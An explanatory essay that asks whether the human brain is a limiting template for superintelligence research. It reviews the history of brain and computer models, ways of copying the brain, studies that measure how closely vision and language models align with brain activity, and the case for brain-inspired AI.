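# Is the Human Brain a Limiting Template for Superintelligence Research?

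## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has borrowed from the study of the brain since before the field had a name, but researchers disagree about how much it should borrow. Some want advanced AI to follow the design of the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence (the ability to learn a wide range of tasks) available to study. Critics answer that restricting the field to brain-like designs would slow progress or produce machines that could not far exceed human ability. The disagreement is sharpest over superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, a level no brain has reached.

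The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in the late 1990s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and scientific creativity, and left open how anyone would build it. Sanders and Casar have since set a lower threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they proposed in the US Congress in September 2026. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A machine that only equalled people at everything would be a superintelligence under the bill but not under Bostrom's definition. Whether the brain is a limiting template is a question about Bostrom's higher threshold, since a machine that only equals people may already have reached the limit the critics have in mind.

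### Architecture, training and scale

An architecture is the arrangement of a system's parts and the connections between them. It is separate from the system's training data, the goals engineers give it and the chips it runs on.

Today's general-purpose AI systems are artificial neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of simple connected units, which engineers call neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Data pass through the layers in order, and each layer transforms what it receives from the one before. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces. The network learns these features during training; nobody programs them by hand. A training algorithm measures the network's error on an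 example, adjusts the weights to reduce that error slightly, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

Most leading systems use a kind of neural network called the transformer. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, explains it for mathematicians. Software cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of processing blocks then updates these lists again and again, with a mechanism called attention that gives more influence to the most relevant parts of the text. At the end comes a probability for every token that might follow. Training lowers a quantity called the loss,

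$$-\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1}),$$

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. Williamson reproduces a small example in which a transformer trained on Shakespeare has to continue the words "to be or not". After 200 training steps it produces near-random letters, and after 2,400 a passable imitation of a play.

Scaling means making the model larger and training it on more data with more computation. Researchers have found that the loss then falls in a regular way, roughly as

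$$L(N, D) = L_{\infty} + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, $D$ the amount of training data, and $L_{\infty}$ a floor that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The remaining letters are constants. As Williamson notes, there is little theory to explain the exponents, but the regularity accounts for much of the money in AI, because a company can estimate the gain from a bigger model before paying for it.

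By late 2026 these methods had advanced considerably. In early May, Williamson was still preparing slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes help with research. About four months later, he found it hard not to see a turning point for all of mathematics. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, and Sanders announced the proposed ban the same day, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

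### Brains and computers as models of each other

The modern idea of a computer began with a person doing calculations, which is what "computer" meant in the 1930s. In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1936) tried to define precisely what such a person can possibly do. He imagined the work on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, and removed whatever was not essential. The page does not need two dimensions, so he replaced it with a long tape of squares. The symbols must be finite in number, or some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only so many squares at a glance and has only finitely many "states of mind". Every calculation then breaks down into tiny steps in which the person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps passes into another state of mind.

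In this scheme, a state of mind does nothing except determine the next step. Turing pointed out that the person could stop after each step, leave a note of instructions, forget everything, and resume the work later from the note. A machine with a finite table of rules can therefore do the same job. One of his example machines has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.

A table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape too. Turing designed a single fixed machine that reads the table of any other machine from its tape and then carries out that machine's steps. This universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with finite memory, and its generality makes it slower and increases its energy use. Turing also proved that no such machine can answer certain questions, such as whether an arbitrary machine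 will ever print a 0. He based the design on what a clerk does on paper, not on the anatomy of the brain.

Seven years later, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled the nerve cells themselves in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They started from the observation that a nerve cell, or neuron, either fires or does not. They treated each firing as a true statement and the wiring between neurons as the logic that connects statements. In their model, a neuron fires if enough of its exciting inputs fired one step earlier and no inhibiting input did. A neuron that needs two inputs together works as an "and" gate, one that needs only one of the two works as an "or" gate, and an inhibiting input supplies "not".

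Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels cold. Write $H$ and $C$ for the firing of the heat and cold receptors in the skin, and count time in steps. Two further neurons, one for each sensation, then have to follow these rules:

$$\text{hot}(t) = H(t-1) \ \text{or}\ [\,C(t-3)\ \text{and not}\ C(t-2)\,]$$

$$\text{cold}(t) = C(t-2)\ \text{and}\ C(t-1)$$

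A chill that lasts one step sets off the "hot" neuron, and a chill that lasts two steps sets off the "cold" one. McCulloch and Pitts drew a small net of neurons that behaves this way, and proved that a net exists for every rule of this kind, as long as the rule never requires a neuron to fire when nothing has fired before it.

They showed that a net with fixed wiring and loops can imitate one whose wiring changes, as real synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, change with learning. But they cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They also compared their nets with Turing's machines. A net with a tape and the means to read and write on it can compute everything a Turing machine can. Without the tape, it can compute only some of the same numbers.

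The simplified neuron soon influenced computer design. John von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) was the first widely circulated account of a computer that keeps its program in memory. It compared the machine's arithmetic, control and memory units to neurons, and its input and output to the sensory and motor nerves. Von Neumann cited McCulloch and Pitts for a neuron simple enough to imitate with a vacuum tube, and deliberately ignored the more complicated properties of real neurons. He also dropped the comparison when it stopped being useful. Because a tube could react in about a microsecond, while a synapse takes about a millisecond, he preferred a machine that used few tubes and did one thing at a time.

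### Four answers from 2012

In February 2012, *Nature* marked the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth with *Turing centenary* (2012), four short essays on whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. They are still a clear statement of the main positions.

Brooks and Hassabis are the furthest apart. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that modelling brains and computers on each other had led to a dead end. In his account, Turing based computation on a person, neuroscientists then based their picture of the brain on computation, and researchers now run those pictures on computers, hoping to learn how to make computers intelligent. Brooks doubted that such a circular procedure could yield much. He also suspected that Turing's version of computation was too narrow to capture how living things respond to a stream of stimuli, because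 their responses change their surroundings and so change the next stimuli. His history is a little unfair to McCulloch and Pitts. He quoted them as finding that nets "compute only such numbers as can a Turing machine" but left out the tape that a net needs to be equivalent to a Turing machine.

Brooks (2019), in *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, added cases from biology, including one in which experimenters transplanted the brains of flatworms, about 2,000 neurons each, and put some in back to front. Those worms walked backwards for a while and then got better at walking. Brooks thinks growth and local adaptation describe this better than computation does. When a colleague pressed him for an alternative, he admitted that he had not given one, but he hoped for a future mathematics of how small pockets of order combine. He also wondered whether decades of ever-faster chips had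 only given people the feeling of progress. That worry may still be right about neuroscience, but after 2026 it looks weak as a worry about what machines can do.

Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had almost the opposite complaint, that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain. He wanted them to study its algorithms, meaning how it represents the world and works on those representations. Some discoveries, such as the grid cells that animals use for navigation, might suggest new designs. Others might support an existing design, because an algorithm found in the brain is a plausible part of a general AI system. He thought AI researchers should run neuroscience experiments themselves.

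The Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray thought the answer depended on what people wanted to build. If they wanted ever more capable machines, he thought they should use silicon and copper. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, and whose internal workings were not based on the brain. If they wanted to reproduce a human brain, including its sense of self, he thought they would need other materials, perhaps something like living cells. A single synapse contains hundreds of different proteins, and Bray thought it naive to replace it with a line of code. This complexity makes a brain hard to copy, but it is much less clear that it makes a brain hard to match or beat.

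Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, based his argument on the differences between brains and computers as hardware. Signals in the brain travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly than in a modern processor, and the brain compensates with many layers of cells working in parallel. A computer's speed and huge memory favour other strategies. The chess machine Deep Blue evaluated some 200 million moves a second, and Mobileye's pedestrian detector learned from millions of pictures, far more than a brain would need but a number a computer can handle. Even so, Shashua expected AI to advance "in leaps and bounds" if anyone worked out the brain's algorithms, so his view is closer to Hassabis's than his emphasis on brute force suggests.

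Neither approach has clearly prevailed since 2012. The leading systems are layered networks distantly descended from the 1943 model, and much of their ability comes from the quantities of data and calculation that Shashua thought computers should exploit.

### A ceiling or a delay

None of the four proposed that everyone should work only on brain-like designs. Critics make two objections to that stronger proposal, and people in the dispute often confuse them. The capability-limit claim is that a machine built like a brain could not go far beyond human ability. The research-speed claim is that working only on brain-like designs would delay progress, regardless of what such designs could eventually do.

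Restricting research to brain-like designs could slow progress without limiting how intelligent machines eventually become, or limit their intelligence without slowing progress up to that limit. Suppose the brain's algorithms, run on fast chips with a large memory, would outthink any human, but neuroscientists need sixty years to work them out, while engineers who ignore the brain reach the same level in twenty. The restriction then delays researchers by forty years, but the brain sets no ceiling. Or suppose brain-like designs top out slightly above the best humans, however large anyone makes them, but copying a working example is the quickest way to get that far. In that case there is a ceiling, but the restriction doesn't delay researchers in reaching it.

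The words "on the way up" matter because a ceiling can also cause delay. If the ceiling lies below superintelligence, researchers who work only from the brain template will be delayed forever. But even very slow progress does not show that there is a ceiling.

The two claims also need different evidence. A ceiling would have to come from something in the design itself, whereas a delay depends on how fast neuroscience advances and how good the other routes are. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* includes one route that borrows the brain's basic principles without the biological detail, and another that starts from mathematics and works downwards. Researchers confined to the brain would have to give up the mathematical route. How much they lost would depend on whether that route works, which can't be settled by studying neurons. It would also depend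 on how closely a design must resemble the brain to count as brain-like. Hassabis had algorithms in mind, while Bray was thinking of proteins.

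## What counts as a brain-like design

The same brain can be described in terms of its algorithms or its proteins. The usual way to separate these descriptions comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises his scheme as three questions about any system: what problem it solves, how it solves it, and what physical form the solution takes. Marr called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels.

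A child who adds 47 and 38 on paper is solving the same problem as a pocket calculator. Their algorithms are similar, since both add digits column by column and carry, though the calculator uses binary digits. Their physical parts have nothing in common. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that many different algorithms can achieve one goal, and many different materials can run one algorithm. We can therefore infer little about whether two systems share an algorithm or materials from the fact that they share a goal. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes up Marr's own example of bird flight. Feathers alone can't explain how birds fly, because the explanation also needs aerodynamics, which applies equally to aeroplanes.

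The levels are harder to separate in a neural network than in a calculator. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such networks blur the line between algorithm and physical parts. It also mentions a finer division by the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and John Anderson, who separated algorithms from the cognitive architecture that runs them. Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how closely one looks. Researchers had disagreed about whether networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, all learn one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found that their circuits differ but implement the same algorithm at a more abstract level.

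The bottom level may cover the most different things. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a paper on consciousness, divides this level into the system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living body, and the organism's exchange with its surroundings. Brooks's complaint in 2012 that living things change the stimuli they respond to was about this exchange. A perfect copy of a brain with no body would lack that exchange.

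### Five kinds of copying

Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, starts from the physical parts. An accurate enough copy would have the brain's algorithms and abilities even if nobody understood them. The amount of detail required is uncertain. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI means artificial general intelligence), doubts that a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough to preserve someone's personality. He suspects that brain cells also influence one another in ways that such a scan would miss.

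Neuromorphic hardware also copies physical parts, but far fewer of them. Its circuits imitate neurons and synapses, often by exchanging brief pulses, but they can run algorithms that no brain uses. Byrnes sees no sign that such chips will matter for AGI, and says most of the people who work on them want low-power sensors. One reader objected that a machine would need neuromorphic chips to approach the brain's energy efficiency. Byrnes replied that a computer could be about 10,000 times less efficient than a brain before its electricity cost more per hour than his local minimum wage.

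A design can instead borrow a single algorithm from the brain, such as the one behind Hassabis's grid cells, and run it on ordinary chips. The rest of the system need not resemble a brain.

Copying the brain's large-scale organisation is more ambitious. Byrnes uses "brain-inspired" in roughly this sense, to mean the brain's high-level data structures and algorithms, and he explicitly excludes spiking neurons. He describes the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a fairly uniform learning machine that builds a predictive model of the world and uses it to choose actions that bring reward. Older regions such as the brainstem supply evolved instincts. A machine with the same division of labour would count as brain-like, whatever code ran inside each part. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which pairs a slow module with a fast one, is a recent and much smaller attempt at this.

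Byrnes's definition is looser than it looks, because he allows engineers to reinvent the brain's algorithms as well as copy them. His favourite example is a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that produces a rhythm. Biologists have mapped its wiring and still cannot fully explain how it works, but Byrnes can produce a rhythm with one line of Python. The code solves the same problem as the neurons but doesn't seem to resemble them in any other way.

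Finally, engineers can train a model on brain recordings. They adjust an ordinary network's weights until its internal activity predicts what electrodes or scanners recorded. The architecture doesn't change, so any likeness to the brain is in how the trained network represents things, which belongs to Marr's middle level.

A rule that researchers must work only on brain-like designs excludes little if one algorithm borrowed from the brain is enough to qualify, but it excludes nearly everything anyone has built if a design has to emulate the brain.

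### Four hard cases

A convolutional network passes the same small set of weights over every part of an image and measures how well each patch matches them. Cells in the early visual cortex also respond to small patches of what an animal sees, and both systems go from simple features to complex ones. Their organisation is similar, but their connections differ, because the network reuses one set of weights everywhere while each cell in the cortex has its own synapses.

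The case for calling the transformer a brain-like design is weaker. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe it as a circuit designed for the parallel processing of GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI runs. Its units descend from the neuron of McCulloch and Pitts, but so do those of every other neural network, and a definition that includes them all is not very useful. The brain might still do something similar to attention, which Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) treat as an open question in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. For now, the transformer does not count as a brain-like design, though its algorithm could turn out to resemble the brain's by coincidence.

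In a recurrent network, a layer's output can loop back to that layer or to an earlier one. The visual cortex has many such loops, and a network that includes them for that reason copies the brain's organisation. But a loop that runs three times does the same calculation as three identical layers in a row. Han and colleagues cite an argument that a ResNet, a common type of deep network without loops, is essentially recurrent if its layers share their weights. So a recurrent network and a stack of layers can run the same algorithm even though they are built differently.

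A language model that talks like a person matches people at the level of the problem, at least for conversation. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* explains why this doesn't establish a match at the level of the algorithm. Cognitive scientists had taken certain regularities in human behaviour as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols. Neural networks now show similar behaviour, which weakens that inference, because a system can closely approximate symbolic rules without running them. If fluent speech can't reveal which algorithm a person uses, it can't show that a language model uses the same one, and the model may produce humanlike speech by a very different process.

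### How researchers measure brain alignment

These verdicts concern what engineers designed. A trained network might also resemble a brain in ways that nobody designed. Researchers look for this by measuring brain alignment, which is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity.

They show the same images to a model and to an animal or a person. In monkeys, electrodes in the cortex pick up the firing of nearby neurons. In people, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, while EEG and MEG detect electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, use a standard version of the method. Let $z(x)$ be the list of activity values in one layer of the model when it receives image $x$, and $y(x)$ the recorded brain responses to that image.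 A linear map predicts the second from the first:

$$\hat{y}(x) = W z(x) + b.$$

The researchers choose the table of weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to make

$$\sum_{x} \lVert y(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

as small as possible over a set of training images. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a layer can have many thousands of units, enough for an unrestrained map to fit the accidents of the training images. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

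Then comes the test. The researchers leave the map alone, predict the responses to images that played no part in the fitting, and compute the correlation $r$ between prediction and recording. Even a perfect model would not reach 1, since a neuron does not respond identically each time the same picture appears. Repeated viewings give an estimate of the noise ceiling $c$, the best correlation that the recordings allow, and the alignment score is

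$$S = \frac{r}{c}.$$

Suppose that a model has one unit, the brain recording covers one neuron, and the best map on the training images is "twice the unit's activity, plus one". Four new images give these results:

| New image | Model unit | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The map gets the broad trend right but the details wrong, giving a correlation of 0.6. With a noise ceiling of 0.8, the alignment score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The ceiling strongly affects the score in practice, because its average in the eight datasets that Gokce and colleagues used ranges from 0.98 for one set of electrode recordings in monkeys to 0.30 for one set of human EEG.

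The score measures how closely a design resembles the brain, not how capable it is. A perfect copy of a monkey's visual cortex would get the highest possible score but would recognise things no better than a monkey does.

### Vision models that outgrow the monkey

For some years, more capable networks also seemed to resemble the brain more closely. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks with recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the primate visual system that is important for recognising objects. A network trained only to classify objects predicted the responses of these neurons better than one trained to predict those responses. Vision scientists began to hope that better AI would also bring better models of the brain.

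Linsley and colleagues found that this relationship no longer holds in three datasets. The first is a set of monkey IT recordings from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for vision models. Models predicted the neurons' responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose to about 70%. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the responses. Models with higher accuracy explained less.

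The second dataset also comes from IT but has far more detail about each picture. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, had already used it to test 135 networks. The experimenters recorded 95 neurons in two monkeys and showed each animal only 14 images. They shifted each image up to 256 times so that the neurons responded to every part of it in turn, which produced a map of the parts that drive the cells. Neurons in these areas responded to faces, to other objects, and to surroundings that suggest a face. The best-fitting units of one highly accurate network responded strongly to the background.

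In the 2025 comparison, 111 networks matched human accuracy at naming the objects in photographs from a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, and four exceeded it. All four belonged to the EVA family. But one of these, EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted the monkey neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed to run on phones.

The third dataset records people's judgments rather than neural activity. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture they thought helped identify the object. The researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. Agreement peaked with a moderately accurate network that accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps, then dropped steeply for more accurate networks, which relied increasingly on background textures, overall image statistics and even labels in the picture.

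The problem for neuroscientists seems to come more from training than from architecture. Among the more accurate networks, the number of layers, the number of parameters and the choice between convolution and transformer did not explain which ones matched the neurons better. In the 2023 study, the researchers retrained six quite different architectures with an extra penalty for attending to different parts of an image than people do. The retrained networks predicted the monkey neurons significantly better than the best of the others. Brain alignment is therefore a property of the trained system, so a poor score is weak evidence against its architecture.

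### Decline or plateau

Gokce and colleagues got a less dramatic result when they tested more than 600 networks against all eight datasets. Their laboratory had trained the networks under controlled conditions, with different architectures, sizes and amounts of data. Alignment rose with more training and then levelled off on every dataset. More data raised alignment more than a larger model did.

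Their study includes the most direct test of a brain-inspired architecture. CORnet-S is a convolutional network with loops, and its stages represent successive areas of the visual cortex. After very little training it already had a high alignment score, while transformers lagged far behind. The gap narrowed with more training, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. This is the expected effect of an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learner that favours some solutions before it has seen any data. CORnet-S starts with some of what the other networks have to learn from examples, so its advantage fades as they learn it. However, the alignment score measures resemblance, and a network that starts out more like a monkey's cortex does not necessarily learn anything else faster.

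*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024), an earlier study from the same laboratory, makes the plateau look more specific to neurons. It also measured whether networks confuse the same objects that primates confuse. This agreement in behaviour kept improving with scale, and its fitted curve eventually reaches 1, while the curve for neurons stops at 0.48. But the exponent for behaviour is only 0.06, so halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. It is odd that networks make more primate-like mistakes while, in the ClickMe comparison, they rely on less and less human-like parts of the picture. These findings can both be true if there are several ways to arrive at the same mistake.

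One group finds a decline and the other a plateau partly because they study different things. Linsley and colleagues plot alignment against accuracy, for models that many teams trained in different ways, and their neural data come from IT. Gokce and colleagues plot alignment against model size and amount of training, and cover many visual areas. A better recipe can make a model more accurate without making it larger, so the horizontal axes aren't interchangeable.

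The curves matter too. Gokce and colleagues fit

$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha},$$

where $X$ is the amount of data, computation or parameters, $E$ is the level of the plateau, and the other letters are constants. With $A$ and $\alpha$ positive, this curve can rise and flatten but cannot bend down. If alignment fell slightly among the largest models, the formula would still draw a plateau. Linsley and colleagues have the opposite problem. They draw their trend through the best-aligned models at each level of accuracy and split it at a turning point. In the ClickMe comparison the turning point is the best-aligned model of all, and everything to the right of the highest point is lower by definition. The steepness of the drop is informative, but the mere fact of a drop is less so.

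Gokce and colleagues checked accuracy directly and found that, among models that were at least 40% accurate, more accurate ones still had better alignment. The correlations were 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on another collection. But the reversal that Linsley and colleagues describe begins near 70%, and a correlation across all models above 40% could hide it. Better evidence for the plateau is that twelve large models that Gokce and colleagues had not used to fit their curves also followed the predicted trend. Some of these models were trained on more than two billion images.

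A third result comes from Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), who trained several sizes of a vision transformer called DINOv3 from scratch and compared them with human brain scans in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. Alignment rose with each increase in model size, from 0.096 for the smallest of four models to 0.107 for the largest, which has about fifty times as many parameters. This slow rise is close to a plateau. The gains were concentrated in higher areas of the cortex, and a study that looked only at early vision would have found almost none.

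The plateau seems the safer description of the visual system as a whole, but the decline may be real for IT and for the most accurate off-the-shelf models. A fair test would run the EVA models on all eight datasets and fit a curve that can decline. Either way, the old hope has failed, because vision models have kept improving long after the improvements stopped making them much more like a brain.

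Training on brain recordings can raise alignment slightly further. Gokce and colleagues trained a small vision transformer alternately on recordings and ordinary photographs. Its average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and the gains usually carried over to datasets it had not trained on, but its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Alignment also rose and accuracy fell in four other networks. Both changes are small, and the loss of accuracy may come more from this way of training than from any deep conflict between accuracy and alignment with the primate brain.

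### Language models and the three-billion mark

Language models' predictions of brain activity also level off as the models get larger. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used fMRI scans of nine people listening to stories from a radio programme. They gave the same words to models from three families and predicted the scans from the models' internal activity. Models with 3 billion parameters did as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average difference in score between the 3-billion and 14-billion versions was 0.000, while the 1.5-billion version scored 0.07 lower.

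They found that language skill and brain alignment can each drop without the other. Some ways of compressing a model made it worse at syntax and at tracking how sentences connect, but hardly changed how well it predicted the brain. Deleting half the weights of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its alignment only from 0.924 to 0.907. In contrast, the models with about 1 billion parameters kept most of their language skills but matched the brain much less well.

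A score of 0.924 does not indicate a near-perfect model of the brain. Oota and colleagues divide each correlation by a ceiling based on how well one person's scans predict another's, and they include places in the brain where that ceiling is as low as 0.05. Where the ceiling is 0.05, a correlation of 0.046 would give a score of 0.92.

Not all studies find a plateau. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that alignment tends to increase with model size and performance. In one of these, by Antonello and colleagues, alignment rose by about the same amount each time model size doubled. In another, by Hosseini and colleagues, a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already came close to the maximum alignment. Oota and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters, which is small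 compared with current leading models.

Part of the apparent benefit of size could come from the method. A larger model usually produces a longer list of numbers for each word, and a linear map with more numbers to combine can fit the data more closely. When Lin and colleagues, also in the review, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank and in some cases reversed.

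*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) takes this doubt much further. It reanalysed recordings from several existing datasets and required a model to beat a series of strict controls. These included random numbers with the same dimensions as the model's activity, and the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer matched the words. Many comparisons looked positive by ordinary standards, with the model improving on a simple baseline in 196 cases, but none of the 146 combined comparisons passed all the controls. The test could detect real structure, because brain activity from one recording session passed part of it when compared with activity from another session. Jia does not present the result as a general verdict on language models, and few independent recordings were available for some comparisons. Still, it is a good reason to be suspicious of any alignment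 score reported without such controls.

### What a linear map cannot show

A high score shows that a weighted sum of a model's activity can reconstruct part of the brain's activity, but not that the two systems compute that information in the same way. Some of the score does not depend on learning. In the experiment by Raugel and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it.

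Han and colleagues tested the method by replacing the brain with an artificial network. They recorded the network's activity as if it were a brain's and checked whether they could use the usual scores to pick out its architecture from a list of candidates. This was easier than studying a real brain, because the recordings had no noise and the correct architecture was always on the list. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers. But for some layers of a ResNet without loops, the best match was CORnet-S, which has them, so a scientist who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that the network contained loops.

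In another comparison, Han and colleagues found that AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the modern boom in deep learning, predicts recordings from monkey cortex about as well as it predicts another copy of AlexNet trained from different random starting weights. A monkey's visual cortex is not an AlexNet, so a score at that level can't distinguish systems that are built the same way from systems that have learned to respond to similar things. When they compared groups of convolutional networks with groups of transformers, the two groups' scores overlapped in many layers.

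The method is more reliable with more neurons and more natural images, and it can detect some differences in design. Networks whose first stage was built to imitate the primary visual cortex predict activity in that area significantly better than others. For most areas, though, very different architectures score within a few hundredths of one another after the same training, and choosing between them requires anatomical evidence or experiments designed to tell them apart.

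This limits how either side can use alignment scores. Advocates of copying the brain can't cite a high score as proof that today's networks already do so. Their opponents can cite EVA-02, which surpassed people at one visual task while matching monkey neurons no better than a network designed for phones. A close match therefore isn't necessary for superhuman performance at that task. But they can't infer that a machine that closely matched the brain would be stuck at the human level, because none of these experiments built one and tried to improve it.

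## Why some researchers take the brain as a template

Researchers who want to copy the brain give several reasons, though they seldom base their case on alignment scores. Some argue from the fact that brains exist. Others hope the brain's structure will let them avoid a long search through possible designs, want machines to need as little data and electricity as a child does, or expect a humanlike machine to be safer. These reasons support copying different things, so a researcher can accept one and reject the rest.

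### A working example

The human brain is a physical object that can learn to solve an enormous range of problems, so physics must allow such objects. This existence proof is hard to dispute, but it gives no reason to think that copying the brain is the quickest way to build another such object. Birds show that something heavier than air can fly, but engineers built aeroplanes that don't flap their wings. The brain also shows only that human-level intelligence is possible, since no brain is superintelligent.

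Aidan Smith claims about as much as the argument supports. He came from the brain-implant company Neuralink and co-founded Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory trying to make AI learn from far less data. In an interview that appears in AIChief's *Flapping Airplanes AI's future demands radically different approaches*, he treats the brain mainly as evidence that there are alternatives to today's methods, which leaves him free to build something quite unlike a brain.

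*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) grew out of an August 2025 workshop on NeuroAI, meaning AI that draws on neuroscience. Its authors hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, pointing out that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. They call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that having a body may be crucial.

But every agreed example also has a metabolism. Evolution has produced intelligence only in living animals, so we can't tell from them which of their traits intelligence requires and which merely come with being an animal. Language models have no bodies, and in 2026 AI systems built on them produced original proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. The hypothesis now depends heavily on a distinction that Fellous and colleagues draw between "simulated" general intelligence, which they think language models may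 already show, and the "actual" kind.

### A smaller search

A few million parts can be connected in astronomically many ways, most of which do nothing useful. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati who wrote a statement for the workshop report, argues that successful complex systems need particular, varied structures that are rare and hard to find. Evolution found some of these structures, whereas most AI systems start from a regular, generic one and learn the rest, which he thinks is why they need so much data and computation. A researcher who knew the brain's structure could skip many designs that would never work.

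Using the brain as a template saves effort only if reading the structure off a brain is easier than searching without it. Byrnes is optimistic about this, though in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* he concedes that the brain probably does some things in ways nobody will ever untangle. He compares it to a circuit of 37 logic gates, produced by artificial evolution on a chip, that Adrian Thompson described in 1996. The circuit worked, but it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and seemed to exploit stray electrical effects that no engineer would have planned.

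Byrnes argues that what a brain circuit usefully does must be simpler than the circuit itself. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit helps an animal survive, there should be an explanation of what it does in terms of those regularities, and a programmer who has that explanation can write ordinary code that does the same. Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, because everything it does ought to serve prediction and action. He is much less confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps to govern drives such as hunger. An instinct there might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499, which would leave no simple explanation of why it exists. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the nervous system of a worm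 with 100 neurons.

The size of the genome partly supports him. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, so even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain, there would be only one bit for every 25,000 synapses. The genome therefore can't specify each connection. It must encode something far shorter, such as rules for growth and learning, and experience has to fill in the rest.

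Something short can still be hard to discover, though. One of Byrnes's own examples of a simple thing that is hard to explain is the Riemann hypothesis, which takes a line to write down but was still unsolved after 150 years of intense effort when he wrote. Neuroscientists also have the problem of getting their data out of living tissue. Byrnes cites the cells in a frog's eye that detect insects. For over half a century, researchers have debated two rival accounts of how such circuits work, and a 2017 wiring diagram of motion detection in the fruit fly did not settle the debate, even though it showed which synapses excite and which inhibit.

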